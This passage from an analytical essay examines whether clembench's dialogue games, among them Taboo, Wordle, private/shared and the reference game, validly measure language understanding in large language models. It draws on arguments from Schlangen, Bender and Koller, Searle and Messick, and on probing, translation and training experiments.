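Neuroscience offers some independent support. *What does it mean to understand language?* (Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a network in the left half of the brain that responds to language but not to arithmetic or music. This network responds as strongly to "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as to a sensible sentence about walking a dog. Other regions specialise in thinking about people's minds, physical objects or places, whether or not language is involved. Casto and colleagues propose that the language network achieves only shallow understanding, and that deeper understanding depends on sending information to these other regions.

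This fits Schlangen's separation of language from situations and agents, but it doesn't match his nine parts one to one, and Casto and colleagues present it as a hypothesis to test in future experiments. It is also about people, and a computer program might do the same things with different parts.

Schlangen predicts that something like his parts will turn up in capable systems, which makes this an empirical question. One study has looked for situation knowledge. People who read "the fish ate the worm" infer that the worm is no longer alive, and psychologists explain this by saying that readers build a model of the situation. *Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding* (2023) reports implicit models of this kind inside language models, which supports his prediction for one of the nine parts.

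In *Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests*, Momentè, Suglia and colleagues (2025) divide the abilities differently, although Schlangen is a co-author. Their division comes from research on human cognition and has two main branches. Executive functions include working memory, cognitive flexibility, planning and several kinds of reasoning. Social and emotional skills include empathy and theory of mind (working out what other people think and know). The researchers looked for an existing test of each skill so that they could correlate the results with game scores.

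The two divisions can explain the same failure differently. Under Schlangen's division, Wordle tests knowledge of language and the world, but the 2023 models' failure to use its feedback looks more like a weakness in working memory or logical reasoning, so the newer division explains it better. For private/shared, the two divisions give similar explanations, because "agent model" and "theory of mind" are nearly the same idea.

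Momentè and colleagues admit that it is hard to say which abilities underlie performance in games. Their division of abilities also has gaps in practice, because they found no dataset for inhibitory control, the ability to suppress an obvious response. A Taboo player needs this ability to avoid the forbidden words.

### Whether successful behaviour is understanding

Some critics would object to premise 1 no matter how Schlangen divided the ability. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is an intention that people use e to convey. Understanding means recovering i from e. Intentions are about something outside language, such as a window that someone wants open. They argue that a system trained only on text has no access to intentions, so it can't learn meaning however much text it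 processes.

In their best-known illustration, two people on separate desert islands exchange telegraph messages, and a clever octopus taps the cable. It learns the patterns in their messages so well that it can replace one of them in small talk. Then a bear chases the other person, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has no useful answer, because it has never connected the word "sticks" with any object.

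This argument implies that a system trained only on text would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. When Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the bear question, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Current models give sensible advice, but they are not a clean test of the prediction. Bender and Koller were writing about systems trained only to predict text, and developers now also train models on human feedback and often on images. For the same reason, the argument doesn't apply directly to the models that lead clembench today.

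Bender and Koller also accept that people can talk about abstract worlds, such as a computer's file system. The grid in the drawing game might be such a world. A player who fills in the right cells has connected a description with the thing it describes, although in clembench the grid is also text.

The philosopher John Searle raised a more radical objection in 1980. He imagined someone who knows no Chinese but gives fluent written answers in it by following a rule book. If that person doesn't understand Chinese, no amount of successful behaviour, in a game or elsewhere, can prove understanding. Researchers have not resolved this dispute, and the field "remains deeply divided", according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

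Part of the disagreement is about what "understanding" means. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021), a reply to Bender and Koller, argues that there are several kinds. Someone can understand "perform a backflip and land in a split" by knowing how the words relate to other words, by knowing which movements they refer to, or by grasping what the speaker wants. Bender and Koller's definition mainly concerns the third kind. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) distinguishes functional understanding, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, from the embodied and conscious understanding that people have. It argues that language models have a good deal of functional understanding but no embodied or conscious understanding.

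Schlangen's construct is functional, since it concerns the knowledge that a system builds up and uses, whether or not the system experiences anything. But good behaviour isn't enough for him, because the system must also have something like the nine parts. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that, on accounts of understanding that require internal models of the world, a machine without satisfactory ones may lack understanding even if it qualifies on other accounts. A model that won at private/shared without representing what the travel agent knows would not have shown understanding in Schlangen's sense.

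In *On General Language Understanding*, Schlangen (2023) goes further towards the critics. He suggests that language models may be able to *model* language understanding even if they cannot be said to understand, because an answer in ordinary life is also a commitment. If a clerk turns down an application, for example, the applicant can ask why and hold someone responsible if the reasons are bad. Benchmarks treat an answer only as a sign of what is going on inside the system, and Schlangen doubts that commitment is possible without people behind it.

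By his own account, then, a clemscore can be evidence of only part of what people ordinarily mean by understanding. It could still support the claim that one model tracks a situation or a partner better than another, and Searle's argument doesn't count against that claim. Koller and Schlangen both co-wrote the 2025 study by Momentè and colleagues, which evaluates models as "goal-directed language users".

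## What it means for a game to require a capability

According to Premise 3, playing well requires the parts of Schlangen's model, and playing badly shows they are lacking. The developers of clembench usually put this more loosely. Chalamalasetti and colleagues write that a game "challenges" some part of the construct, and they accept a game as a valid instrument if someone can argue how it challenges that part. But "challenges" can mean three different things, and each meaning supports different conclusions from a win or a loss.

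### Necessary, sufficient or explanatory

In the reference game, a player describes one of three grids so that a partner can pick it out. Saying that this game challenges knowledge of the situation could mean that nobody can win without this knowledge (it is necessary) or that everybody who has it will win (it is sufficient). It could also mean that models with better knowledge of the situation score higher because of it.

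Let C stand for "the player has the capability" and W for "the player does well". The capability is necessary for doing well if W → C, and sufficient if C → W.

| Claim | What success shows | What failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| C is necessary (W → C) | C is present | nothing about C |
| C is sufficient (C → W) | nothing about C | C is absent |
| Differences in C explain differences in score | the higher scorer probably has more of C | the lower scorer probably has less of C |

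Premise 3 claims both necessity and sufficiency, and sufficiency is less plausible. A Taboo player might know everything about the target word and still lose by forgetting the rules. A single capability can be sufficient only if the player has everything else the game requires, so a loss shows only that the player lacks something the game requires.

A necessary capability may also explain none of the differences between scores. Every game with English instructions requires English, but all the leading models know English, so knowing it can't be why one beats another. Conversely, a trait can explain differences without being necessary. Height explains a good deal about who succeeds at basketball, although some short people play well and most tall people don't.

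The developers' descriptions of their games mix these claims. They say that Taboo players "must be able" to connect their knowledge of language with their knowledge of the world, which is a claim about necessity. For the reference game, they say that players need knowledge of the world to play efficiently, for instance by saying that a grid looks like a T. But the score records only whether the partner picks the right grid. A describer who lists every filled cell gets the same points, so the score won't reflect this ability unless long lists cause more mistakes.

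Because players can also win by luck, necessity is in practice a matter of degree. If a player with the capability wins the reference game 90% of the time and a player who guesses wins a third of the time, a win is 2.7 times as likely from the capable player (0.9 ÷ 0.33). That makes a win fairly good evidence of the capability. If some other strategy wins 75% of the time without the capability, the ratio drops to 1.2, and a win is very weak evidence.

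### Messick's two threats

Messick's two threats to validity help sort the ways premise 3 can fail. Construct-irrelevant variance, where something other than the construct affects scores, can raise or lower them. Undeserved gains make success weaker evidence that a player has the capability, and undeserved losses make failure weaker evidence that the player lacks it.

Construct underrepresentation occurs when a test leaves out part of the construct. The score may still be a good measure of what the game requires, but it is a mistake to call that "language understanding". Schlangen quotes a criticism of this kind that the philosopher John Haugeland made of SHRDLU, a program from the early 1970s that answered questions and followed typed commands about a simulated world of toy blocks. Haugeland objected that this world contained nothing that could require real understanding, and that it resembled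 a playroom about as closely as a paper plane resembles a duck. Schlangen takes this as a warning to designers of dialogue games, whose worlds are often just as bare.

Reducing one threat can make the other worse. Limiting a game to describing and guessing words removes many irrelevant reasons for failure, but also most of what people do in conversation. A game closer to the furniture scene would cover more of the construct, but a model could fail at it for many more reasons.

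### Winning without the capability

*Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) describes two imaginary systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks up the answer in a table of past measurements and gets 83% of the test items right, but it has no answer for any time missing from the table. The other calculates d = ½gt², which ignores air resistance, and gets 76%. Someone who thinks test performance simply is understanding has to prefer the table, while someone who treats performance as evidence of what is inside the system can prefer the equation. Schlangen's view that good behaviour isn't enough fits the second position.

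Memorised play resembles the table and is difficult to measure. *Watson & Holmes* (Leelawat and Griffin, 2026) discusses WHODUNIT, a benchmark on which models read published mysteries by writers such as Agatha Christie and name the culprit. GPT-4o got 84% right, and its accuracy fell by only about 1–3% when the testers changed the characters' names. Leelawat and Griffin take the drop as a sign that the model had seen the stories in training. But a small drop is ambiguous, because memory may have contributed little or GPT-4o may have recognised the plots despite the new names. For their own benchmark, they chose a detective board game whose publisher doesn't distribute the cases online.

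New instances are easy for clembench's developers to make, but rule out only memorised answers. A model may still have learned a strategy, such as a good opening guess in Wordle, from games people have played.

Players can also win with a strategy the designer didn't intend. In private/shared, for example, a model can work out what the travel agent knows by checking what it has already told the agent. A record of the conversation is enough to answer one of the questions in the developers' example, "Have you informed the travel agent about your class preference?" In 2023, Claude and GPT-4 mainly erred by treating information they had already given as still private. A poor record of the conversation would explain this just as well as a poor understanding of what the agent knows.

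The developers of clembench documented the clearest case themselves when they extended the benchmark from text to images. *Using Game Play to Investigate Multimodal and Conversational Grounding* (Hakimov, Abdullayeva and colleagues, 2025) tested models on the reference game with photographs, computer-generated scenes, grids and boards of puzzle pieces. The developers expected that a high score would require the describer to compare the three pictures and mention what set the target apart. For example, if only the other two pictures contain cars, "the one without cars" is enough to identify the target.

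The high scores surprised the researchers, so they read the transcripts. The GPT-4 models mostly described the target in such detail that their partner could identify it without comparing the pictures. GPT-4V's descriptions averaged 27 tokens (words or pieces of words) and GPT-4o's averaged 20, while Gemini's and Claude's averaged 14. The researchers found few negative descriptions like the one about cars, and in a separate check they found that the other two pictures had no effect. They concluded that the game, in its current form, tends to test "deep captioning", the ability to describe a picture in detail.

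This is strong evidence that a model can win without comparing the pictures. Long captions may not be the only alternative, though, since one of the Claude models scored highest in the game, with 81 out of 100. Every model did badly on the boards of puzzle pieces, but Hakimov and colleagues suspect that the models' image processing couldn't distinguish the pieces. If so, those failures aren't evidence about the ability to compare pictures either.

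MatchIt, another game in the study, has a similar weakness. Each player sees one picture, and the two ask each other questions to find out whether their pictures are identical. The researchers expected very different pictures to be the easiest, because the opening descriptions would already clash. The models did best when the pictures were the same, which suggests that they compared less than expected. The scores are also hard to interpret because two-thirds of the pairs differ, so players who always answered "different" would score about 67. InternVL2-8B, a small open model, scored 68. It may have compared the pictures, but the score alone isn't evidence of that.

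Hakimov and colleagues acknowledge that good captioning allows simpler strategies than the ones they wanted to test. They argue that the measurements are still significant because models have room to improve. That is a fair reason to treat the game as a test of something, but not to claim that it tests contrastive description. They suggest changing the games, for instance by rewarding short descriptions.

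### Losing despite having the capability

Psychologists distinguish competence, an underlying ability, from performance, how that ability shows on a particular occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives the example of a child who fails a test about other people's false beliefs because she doesn't understand the wording of the question. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) criticize researchers for applying the distinction to language models in only one direction, doubting that success shows competence but readily accepting failure as proof that it is missing. They use the term auxiliary factors for possible causes of failure other than a lack of competence.

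clembench's strict format checks are one such factor. In private/shared, a model that had used the wrong label would sometimes use the right one after the Game Master repeated the prompt with a general reminder to answer carefully. The reminder didn't say what had been wrong, so the model must already have been able to use the label. In the drawing game, GPT-4 finished fewer episodes than GPT-3.5 (78% against 98%), but its quality score on the finished ones was much higher (89 against 60). Transcripts showed that GPT-4 tended to write out several turns of instructions at once. That is a failure to follow the rules, but it is poor evidence that GPT-4 can't describe a grid.

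If any failure could be blamed on an auxiliary factor, no game could show that a model lacks a capability. Millière and Rathkopf therefore require that an auxiliary demand lower performance and be distinct from the capability being tested. They illustrate this with an experiment by Hu and Frank. Models often do worse when asked whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" is better English than when researchers compare the probabilities the models assign to the two sentences. Having to answer the question lowers performance, and judging grammar explicitly is a different ability from being sensitive to it, so the question is an auxiliary demand. The label in private/shared also meets both conditions.

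Wordle's dependence on spelling is harder to judge. A language model receives text as tokens, so "apple" may reach it as a single unit, and it has to learn separately which letters the word contains. In one episode with a clue and a critic, GPT-4 got the clue "display", guessed "screen" and wrongly said that the word has five letters. When the Game Master asked again, it guessed "panel". It had clearly understood the clue but miscounted the letters. Clues also raised GPT-4's scores a great deal overall, as one would expect if it was better with meanings than with letters.

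Tokens can't be the whole explanation, however, because most models also failed to use Wordle's feedback, which lists the letters one by one. Spelling may also be relevant to the construct. Schlangen's "language model" is knowledge of how forms relate to meanings, and a word's spelling could reasonably count as part of its form. If so, a spelling mistake in Wordle would be a real but minor failure in the construct.

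Researchers have had a similar dispute about analogies. Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or beat people at puzzles such as working out how one string of letters changes into another and applying the same change to a new string. Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, and the models did worse, which they took as a sign that the models lack general analogical reasoning. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the new alphabet, which models do badly without tools. People also have to keep count, but they can look back at the printed alphabet. Millière and Rathkopf conclude that a demand can be trivial for people but hard for a model, so designers can't rely on their own sense of what is easy.

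A model may also need more computation than the test allows. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that had to complete a sentence about making lamps from glow sticks in jars, in which someone "had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big". The same model, given the same question, preferred "jars" after a few internal steps but "glow sticks" after more. If a model loses a game that leaves little room for reasoning, the loss therefore shows only that the model failed under that limit.

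### When researchers disagree about what a game tests

Even when a game clearly requires some ability, people may disagree about which one. Leelawat and Griffin discuss GameArena, a benchmark of three games that a person plays with a model (not the similarly named platform from Google DeepMind and Kaggle). In one of the games, Akinator, the model must identify an object by asking questions that the person answers with yes, no or uncertain.

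Leelawat and Griffin think Akinator mostly tests abduction, the search for the best explanation of the available facts. The usual claim is that it tests deduction, in which a conclusion follows from the premises by logical rules. But the model rarely has enough information to prove what the object is, so it has to pick the most plausible candidate and revise its choice as answers come in. Leelawat and Griffin also think GameArena's Bluffing game, in which the model judges whether a person's story is true, mixes abduction with induction (generalising from observations).

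Leelawat and Griffin argue from the rules of the games and report no experiment on what models do when they play. A small change in the rules could also change which label fits. If the players agreed on a short list of objects and every reply were a reliable yes or no, the model could eliminate candidates until one was left, which is deduction. The disagreement still matters for interpreting a low score, which would imply poor deduction under GameArena's label and poor abduction under Leelawat and Griffin's.

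A game's name doesn't show which capabilities it requires either. In GameArena's version of Taboo, the person asks questions to trick the model into saying a secret word, and the model tries to work out the word before being tricked into saying it. This requires some suspicion of the other player, whereas the players in clembench's Taboo are on the same side.

### Potemkin understanding

The most general challenge to premise 3 concerns why people trust tests. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that a short exam works for people because they misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so an examiner can find the mistake with a few questions.

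They state this formally. Let X be the set of all strings relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation is a function f: X → {0, 1} that marks each string as valid or invalid, and f\* is the correct interpretation. Let F_h be the set of interpretations that people might hold. A keystone is a minimal set of items S such that any f in F_h that agrees with f\* on all of S must be f\* itself. For people, passing a keystone test therefore guarantees understanding.

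Models have their own set of possible interpretations, F_l. If F_l contains a wrong interpretation that agrees with the correct one, f\*, on every item in the test S, a model can pass without understanding the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend. In their opening example, GPT-4o correctly explains an ABAB rhyme scheme, fills a gap in a poem with a word that doesn't rhyme, and then recognises that the word doesn't rhyme.

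To find out how often models can define a concept but not use it, the researchers first asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, it then had to classify examples, produce examples under given constraints, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit the concept.

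Two further tests needed no human graders. In the first, a model produced an example or a non-example of a concept and later judged whether it was an example. In the second, a model that had correctly answered an exam question then wrote related questions, answered them and graded its own answers. The researchers call the rate of disagreement in the second test a lower bound, because the test misses cases where a model accepts its own wrong answer.

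| Test | Published rate | Plain error or disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying examples | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Producing examples | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing examples | 0.40 | 40% |
| Judging its own examples | 0.22 | 11% |
| Grading its own answers | 0.62 | 31% |

The published rates for classifying and for the two self-checks are double the plain rates, so that 1 corresponds to guessing. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, objects that doubling makes the rates look bigger. But the post also halves the rates for producing and editing, which the researchers had not doubled, so its figures for those tasks are too low.

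The post's other objections are stronger. Students memorise definitions they can't apply, so a correct definition doesn't guarantee understanding even in people. The researchers also never gave the tasks to people, so the human error rate is unknown. The post still accepts the results as some evidence that models generalise badly, and suggests that people would make fewer mistakes.

Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated both points. They simulated a stricter keystone, which added several correct classifications to the definition, and found that it made success on ten further questions only modestly more likely. They also address the worry that the tasks might be too hard for people by giving examples of mistakes that nobody who understood the concept would make, but examples are a weak substitute for a human comparison group. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses "anthropofabulation",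 the philosopher Cameron Buckner's name for the bias of judging other minds against an inflated idea of what people can do. This bias is hard to rule out without a human error rate.

The formal argument also supports less than the paper's summary claims. Mancoridis and colleagues show that a keystone test works for models if F_l = F_h, but this doesn't support their further claim that tests are valid *only* if models misunderstand as people do. A test would still work for a model with a misunderstanding that no human has had, provided that misunderstanding led to at least one wrong answer. This fits Millière and Rathkopf's earlier warning against "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that a system lacks real competence if it solves a problem differently from people. Testers need to worry about misunderstandings that their questions don't detect, whether or not people share them.

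Such misunderstandings are plausible because later studies have also found that models apply concepts inconsistently. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) reports that a model might accept "a person breathing" as a plausible event but reject "a dentist breathing". *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) tests abstract concepts using puzzles with ten questions each. The open model Qwen3.5-27B averaged above 60% on two groups of concepts but answered all ten questions correctly in only 23% of the puzzles.

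For clembench, this matters most in Taboo. A good clue is close to a definition, and the models in the potemkin study defined concepts almost perfectly. A win at Taboo is therefore weak evidence that a model can use the word properly elsewhere. Self-play weakens the evidence further, because a describer that uses "ugly" in a strange sense has a partner that uses it the same way. The two may win with a clue that would have confused a human partner.

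## Experiments that test whether a game requires the capability

People who read the same rules can disagree about what a game requires, as they do about Akinator, and an experiment can sometimes settle the disagreement. If playing well requires some capability, making that capability harder to use should lower scores, and a player without it should lose. Researchers have tested predictions like these by changing games, translating them, looking for the capability inside the network, and training models on some games to see what else improves.

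### Changing the game

The first version of clembench already included a small experiment of this kind, because it had three versions of Wordle. The models of 2023 earned these quality scores:

| Model | Plain Wordle | With a verbal clue | With a clue and a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.67 | 49.67 | 49.11 |
| Claude 1.3 | 0 | 30.56 | 30.77 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 28.57 | 13.19 |

Chalamalasetti and colleagues interpret the clue's effect as a sign that the models can handle verbal definitions. GPT-4 evidently knew enough about language and the world to do fairly well with a clue, so something other than a lack of that knowledge must explain its score of 3.67 without one.

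A clue like "pack of lions" nearly gives away the answer PRIDE, so it makes the puzzle easier for anyone. A fairer comparison would include another kind of hint that rules out about as many words, such as the first two letters. Chalamalasetti and colleagues write that GPT-4 benefited from the critic, but their results table shows a drop of half a point, which is too small to be meaningful with 30 puzzles per version.

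*Witness* (2026) used a better control. Its puzzle games have hidden rules that the player has to discover. For eight of the games, the researchers added the rules to the prompt and compared the results with those from a prompt of the same length that gave only general advice. The rules raised the score of one model, Opus-5, by 34.1 points to 97.8, and it solved every level in all 40 runs, so its main difficulty had been finding the rules. A second model still had substantial trouble when given the rules. Without this experiment, low scores from the two models would have seemed to show the same weakness.

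Changing what players know about each other can also change what a game tests. In a clue-giving game from *Beneath the Surface* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 had both read a set of stories that a third player, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had not. When the researchers told the two models that they shared this knowledge, the models often referred to the stories in their clues. When the researchers didn't tell them, the models' reasoning showed little sign that either had worked it out. Players who are told what their partner knows can therefore win without being able to infer it. That ability is a large part of what Schlangen means by an agent model.

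Other experiments keep a game's logic and change its appearance. A model that reasons from the rules should play about as well in the disguised game, while one that relies on remembering the familiar game should play worse. In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, Rada and Lisý (2026) disguised tic-tac-toe as a number game. Players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. The nine numbers fit into a three-by-three square in which every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, so the game is equivalent to tic-tac-toe. In a harder version, they added 5 to every number, making the winning total 30. In another, the players crossed a river in three jumps.

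Six small and mid-sized models played 100 games of each version against a perfect opponent. The disguises made little difference overall. With 5 added to the numbers, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite chose an optimal move 99.1% of the time, compared with 95.6% in ordinary tic-tac-toe. But GPT-5 nano's rate fell from 88.0% to 78.5%, and GPT-OSS 120B's from 90.1% to 77.9%.

A model may still recognise the disguised game and rely on memory. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite named tic-tac-toe in 92% of its reasoning summaries for the first number game. After Rada and Lisý added 5, it did so in only 26% but still played almost perfectly. It may have recognised the game without saying so, but memory seems a poor explanation for its success.

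Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026), in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, found larger effects with 35 games whose rules they gave in a formal logical language. In one task, a model received the rules and five moves and had to work out the resulting state. The researchers then replaced meaningful names such as "capture" with numbered placeholders, unrelated English words or random strings. Gemini 2.5 Pro got the state exactly right 73% of the time with the original names and 52–64% with the replacements. GPT-OSS 120B dropped from 39% to between 1% and 8%. Every model did worst with unrelated English words. The researchers call the overall decline mild, which fits Gemini 2.5 Pro much better than GPT-OSS.

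They also noticed that the Gemini models misapplied the rules of a game called Farmers. As written, the rules make a player who buys or grows one kind of goods lose all the others, apparently by oversight. The models filled in the missing rules and let the player keep everything, which is sensible, but the task was to apply the rules as written. A model playing Taboo could likewise be following rules it learned elsewhere rather than those in the prompt, and its score would be the same as long as the two sets of rules agree.

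Renaming doesn't always lower scores. In the text games of *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026), the open model Qwen3.5-27B did about equally well with meaningful names and nonsense syllables on one type of task, and slightly better with nonsense syllables on another. How much a model relies on familiar words seems to depend on both the model and the task.

Familiarity can affect performance even when the rules and their wording stay the same. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) asked models for the best move in 1,500 chess positions. A third were well-known openings, a third came from random legal play, and a third had pieces scattered at random over the board. The models made illegal moves much more often as the positions became less familiar. A model that had fully mastered the rules wouldn't break them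 more often just because a board looked strange. However, Pleiss and colleagues ran the newest models, including Claude Opus 4.6, at their lowest reasoning settings, and GPT-5 did better when it could reason for longer.

The most direct way to test whether a game requires a capability is to see whether a player without it can win. In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) trained a model with 25 million parameters only on chess positions and their best moves. It outscored ChessGPT, a language model with three billion parameters whose training included chess text from the web, on 600 checkmate puzzles. The smaller model's training data contained no English sentences, so solving those puzzles can't require understanding English.

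If a program that doesn't understand language can score well on a game, the game doesn't require that understanding. This test works on chess, and also on games that supposedly involve more language. A short program with a word list can solve plain Wordle by crossing out every word that doesn't fit the feedback, so a high score doesn't require knowing what any word means.

### Changing the language

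If succeeding at a game requires knowing the language it is played in, models should do worse in languages they know less well. The reference game suits this test because its grids stay the same in every language. Beyer and colleagues asked native speakers to translate its prompts from English into eight other languages. The table below gives results for GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, the leading models of early 2024. Claude finished every episode, so the table gives only its quality score.

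| Language | GPT-4: percentage played | GPT-4: quality | Claude: quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 100 | 87.22 | 77.22 |
| Italian | 100 | 89.44 | 72.22 |
| Chinese | 72.78 | 88.55 | 68.89 |
| German | 100 | 85.56 | 71.11 |
| Japanese | 100 | 85.56 | 68.89 |
| Portuguese | 100 | 81.11 | 73.33 |
| Turkmen | 98.33 | 75.14 | 61.11 |
| Turkish | 100 | 50.0 | 58.89 |
| Telugu | 99.44 | 35.2 | 52.22 |

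In Telugu, GPT-4 followed the required format almost perfectly but picked the right grid only slightly more often than the 33% expected from guessing. The grids and rules were the same as in English, so the low score is good evidence that success depends on command of the language. In Chinese, GPT-4 broke the format in more than a quarter of the episodes but did as well on the rest as it did in English.

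The Turkish result is harder to explain, because GPT-4 did much worse in Turkish than in Turkmen, a related language with far fewer speakers and presumably much less training text. A problem with the Turkish prompts may have lowered the scores. Because GPT-4 played both sides, the scores don't show whether it described the grids badly or misunderstood good descriptions. Pairing it with a person who speaks Turkish would help show which.

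The leading models of 2026 have largely overcome this weakness. In the 30-language study by Hakimov and colleagues, GPT-5.4 had a clemscore of 92.0 in Maltese, about the same as in English. The open models still had great difficulty with small languages. Mistral Large 3, for example, scored 54.6 in English and 12.3 in Maltese.

GPT-5.4's lowest score in an official EU language was 74.1 in Romanian, which is surprising because far more people write Romanian than Maltese. Claude Opus 4.8 also scored below its average in Romanian, so the game materials may be at fault. One language model translated the games and another checked them, but native speakers verified only six languages, and Romanian was not one of them. The Taboo and Wordle words also differ between languages, so some languages may have harder puzzles. Hakimov and colleagues found that in every language at least one model could finish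 86% or more of the episodes, which rules out a badly broken translation, though a translation could still be confusing.

Even a well-controlled translation experiment tests only one part of Schlangen's model, knowledge of the language. To test whether the reference game requires knowledge of the situation, researchers would have to change the grids and keep the language the same.

### Looking inside the model

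A third approach, which Schlangen suggested in his original proposal, is to look for the capability in the network itself. If private/shared requires a player to keep track of what the travel agent knows, the network's internal state should contain that information during the game. Researchers check this by training a small separate program, called a probe, to predict the information from the numbers the network computes as it processes the text.

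Madureira and Schlangen (2022), in *Can Visual Dialogue Models Do Scorekeeping?*, tested whether a probe could distinguish private from shared information using neural networks' representations of visual dialogs. In these dialogs, only the person answering the questions can see the picture. A fact such as "it is sunny" is private until the answerer mentions it, and shared from then on. The networks were older systems built only for visual dialog, and they processed transcripts of the conversations rather than taking part in them.

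Halfway through the conversations, the probe was right 77–79% of the time. When Madureira and Schlangen trained it with random or empty values in place of the network's state, it was still right 60–69% of the time. Some kinds of fact tend to come up early in a conversation and others late, so the probe could do fairly well from the facts alone. The networks therefore held some information about what was shared, but less than the raw accuracy suggests. People were right 97.5% of the time on a small sample.

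The networks' record was also unstable. The probe's answer changed from private to shared exactly once, and at the right moment, for only 38% of the facts. Madureira and Schlangen suggest that the original task did little to reward tracking which facts were shared. This fits Schlangen's view that visual dialog doesn't make a program model its partner.

Finding information with a probe doesn't show that the model uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives three reasons. The probe may have picked up something else that is correlated with the information, as word frequency is with part of speech. The later layers may not use the information. And a powerful enough probe can find patterns in noise.

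The best-known attempt to rule out these possibilities used the board game Othello, in which players place discs and flip their opponent's. Researchers trained a model on lists of moves, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. *Agentic Large Language Models* recounts that probes could still recover the whole board from the model's internal state. When the researchers edited that state to change a disc's colour, the model predicted moves that were legal on the edited board, so it was evidently using its internal board to choose moves.

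*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examined how much of the probes' accuracy required tracking the flips. When the probe classified each square as black, white or empty, it was right 89% of the time. Knowing only who had placed each disc, and ignoring all flips, would give about 80% accuracy, so the probe closed only 45% of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score. When the probe instead classified discs as "mine" or "theirs" from the current player's point of view, it reached 99% and closed 92% of the gap. The evidence for an internal board is therefore strong when the probe classifies discs relative to the current player.

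Results from other game-playing models are less encouraging. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) compared two directions in a network's internal state, one that changes the board the probe reads and one that changes the model's next move. The two were almost at right angles, so moving the internal state along the first would hardly affect the next move. The model seemed to make little use of the board information that the probe could read.

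Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, found a similar gap in small language models they had trained to play tic-tac-toe. Probes could perfectly distinguish possible boards from boards that no legal game can reach, but the models answered both kinds with an ordinary move. This may not count heavily against the models, because they had learned to supply a move, and a person with the same instructions might do so too.

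Two studies of models that don't play games help explain such results. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke a network's activity into separate features and removed some of them. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output changed the output much more often than removing those that mattered only to the probe. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied networks that count objects in images. In the middle layers, replacing the parts of the network that represent the objects changed the answer, even though probes found little information about the count there. In the last layer, probes could read the count from those parts, but replacing them no longer affected the answer.

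Because of the second kind of mismatch, a failed probe doesn't prove that a model lacks a capability. To support premise 3, researchers would need to combine probing with an intervention like the one in Othello. In private/shared, they could find the state that records whether the travel agent knows the destination and switch it without changing the conversation. If the model then gave the opposite answer about what the agent knows, it would be using a record of its partner's knowledge. If its answer stayed the same, it might be working it out from the transcript each time, as a player with no agent model could.

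### Training on the game

In the last kind of experiment, researchers train a model on some games and test it on others. If the training games require a general capability and training improves it, the model's scores should also rise on other games that require it. If scores rise only on the games used in training, the model has probably learned something specific to them.

In *PLAYPEN*, Horst, Mazzaccara and colleagues (2025) tried this with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from 2024. They trained it on Taboo, private/shared, the drawing game, the reference game and the three versions of Wordle. They then tested it on new instances of these games and on games it hadn't been trained on, such as Codenames and navigating a map. They also tested it on IFEval, a standard test of following instructions.

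In imitation training, the model learned to reproduce successful episodes that many models had played. In reinforcement learning, it played each instance eight times, and training made the better-scoring attempts more likely. Horst and colleagues also trained a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, by imitation, but reinforcement learning at that size was too expensive for them.

| Model and training | Clemscore on trained games | Clemscore on unseen games | IFEval |
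|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, before training | 19.39 | 24.58 | 76.88 |
| 8B, imitation | 40.11 | 22.53 | 67.25 |
| 8B, reinforcement learning | 24.89 | 33.92 | 76.67 |
| 70B, before training | 37.24 | 47.37 | 85.16 |
| 70B, imitation | 53.60 | 54.40 | 79.38 |

Imitation doubled the small model's clemscore on the trained games, mainly because the quality of its play rose from 33 to 57. Its clemscore on unseen games fell slightly. Its IFEval score also dropped by almost ten points, so it may have got too used to the formats of the trained games. That would not explain why its quality stayed at about 45 even in the unseen games it finished. Most of what it learned seems to have been specific to the trained games, so a player can improve a great deal at games such as Taboo and Wordle without improving at a more general capability.

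Reinforcement learning raised the clemscore on unseen games by more than nine points, as premise 3 predicts. Most of this gain came from breaking fewer rules, which allowed more episodes to finish. The share of finished episodes rose from 55% to 67%, and their quality rose from 45 to 50. If only the share of finished episodes had risen, the clemscore would have been about 30.4, and if only quality had risen, about 27.5.

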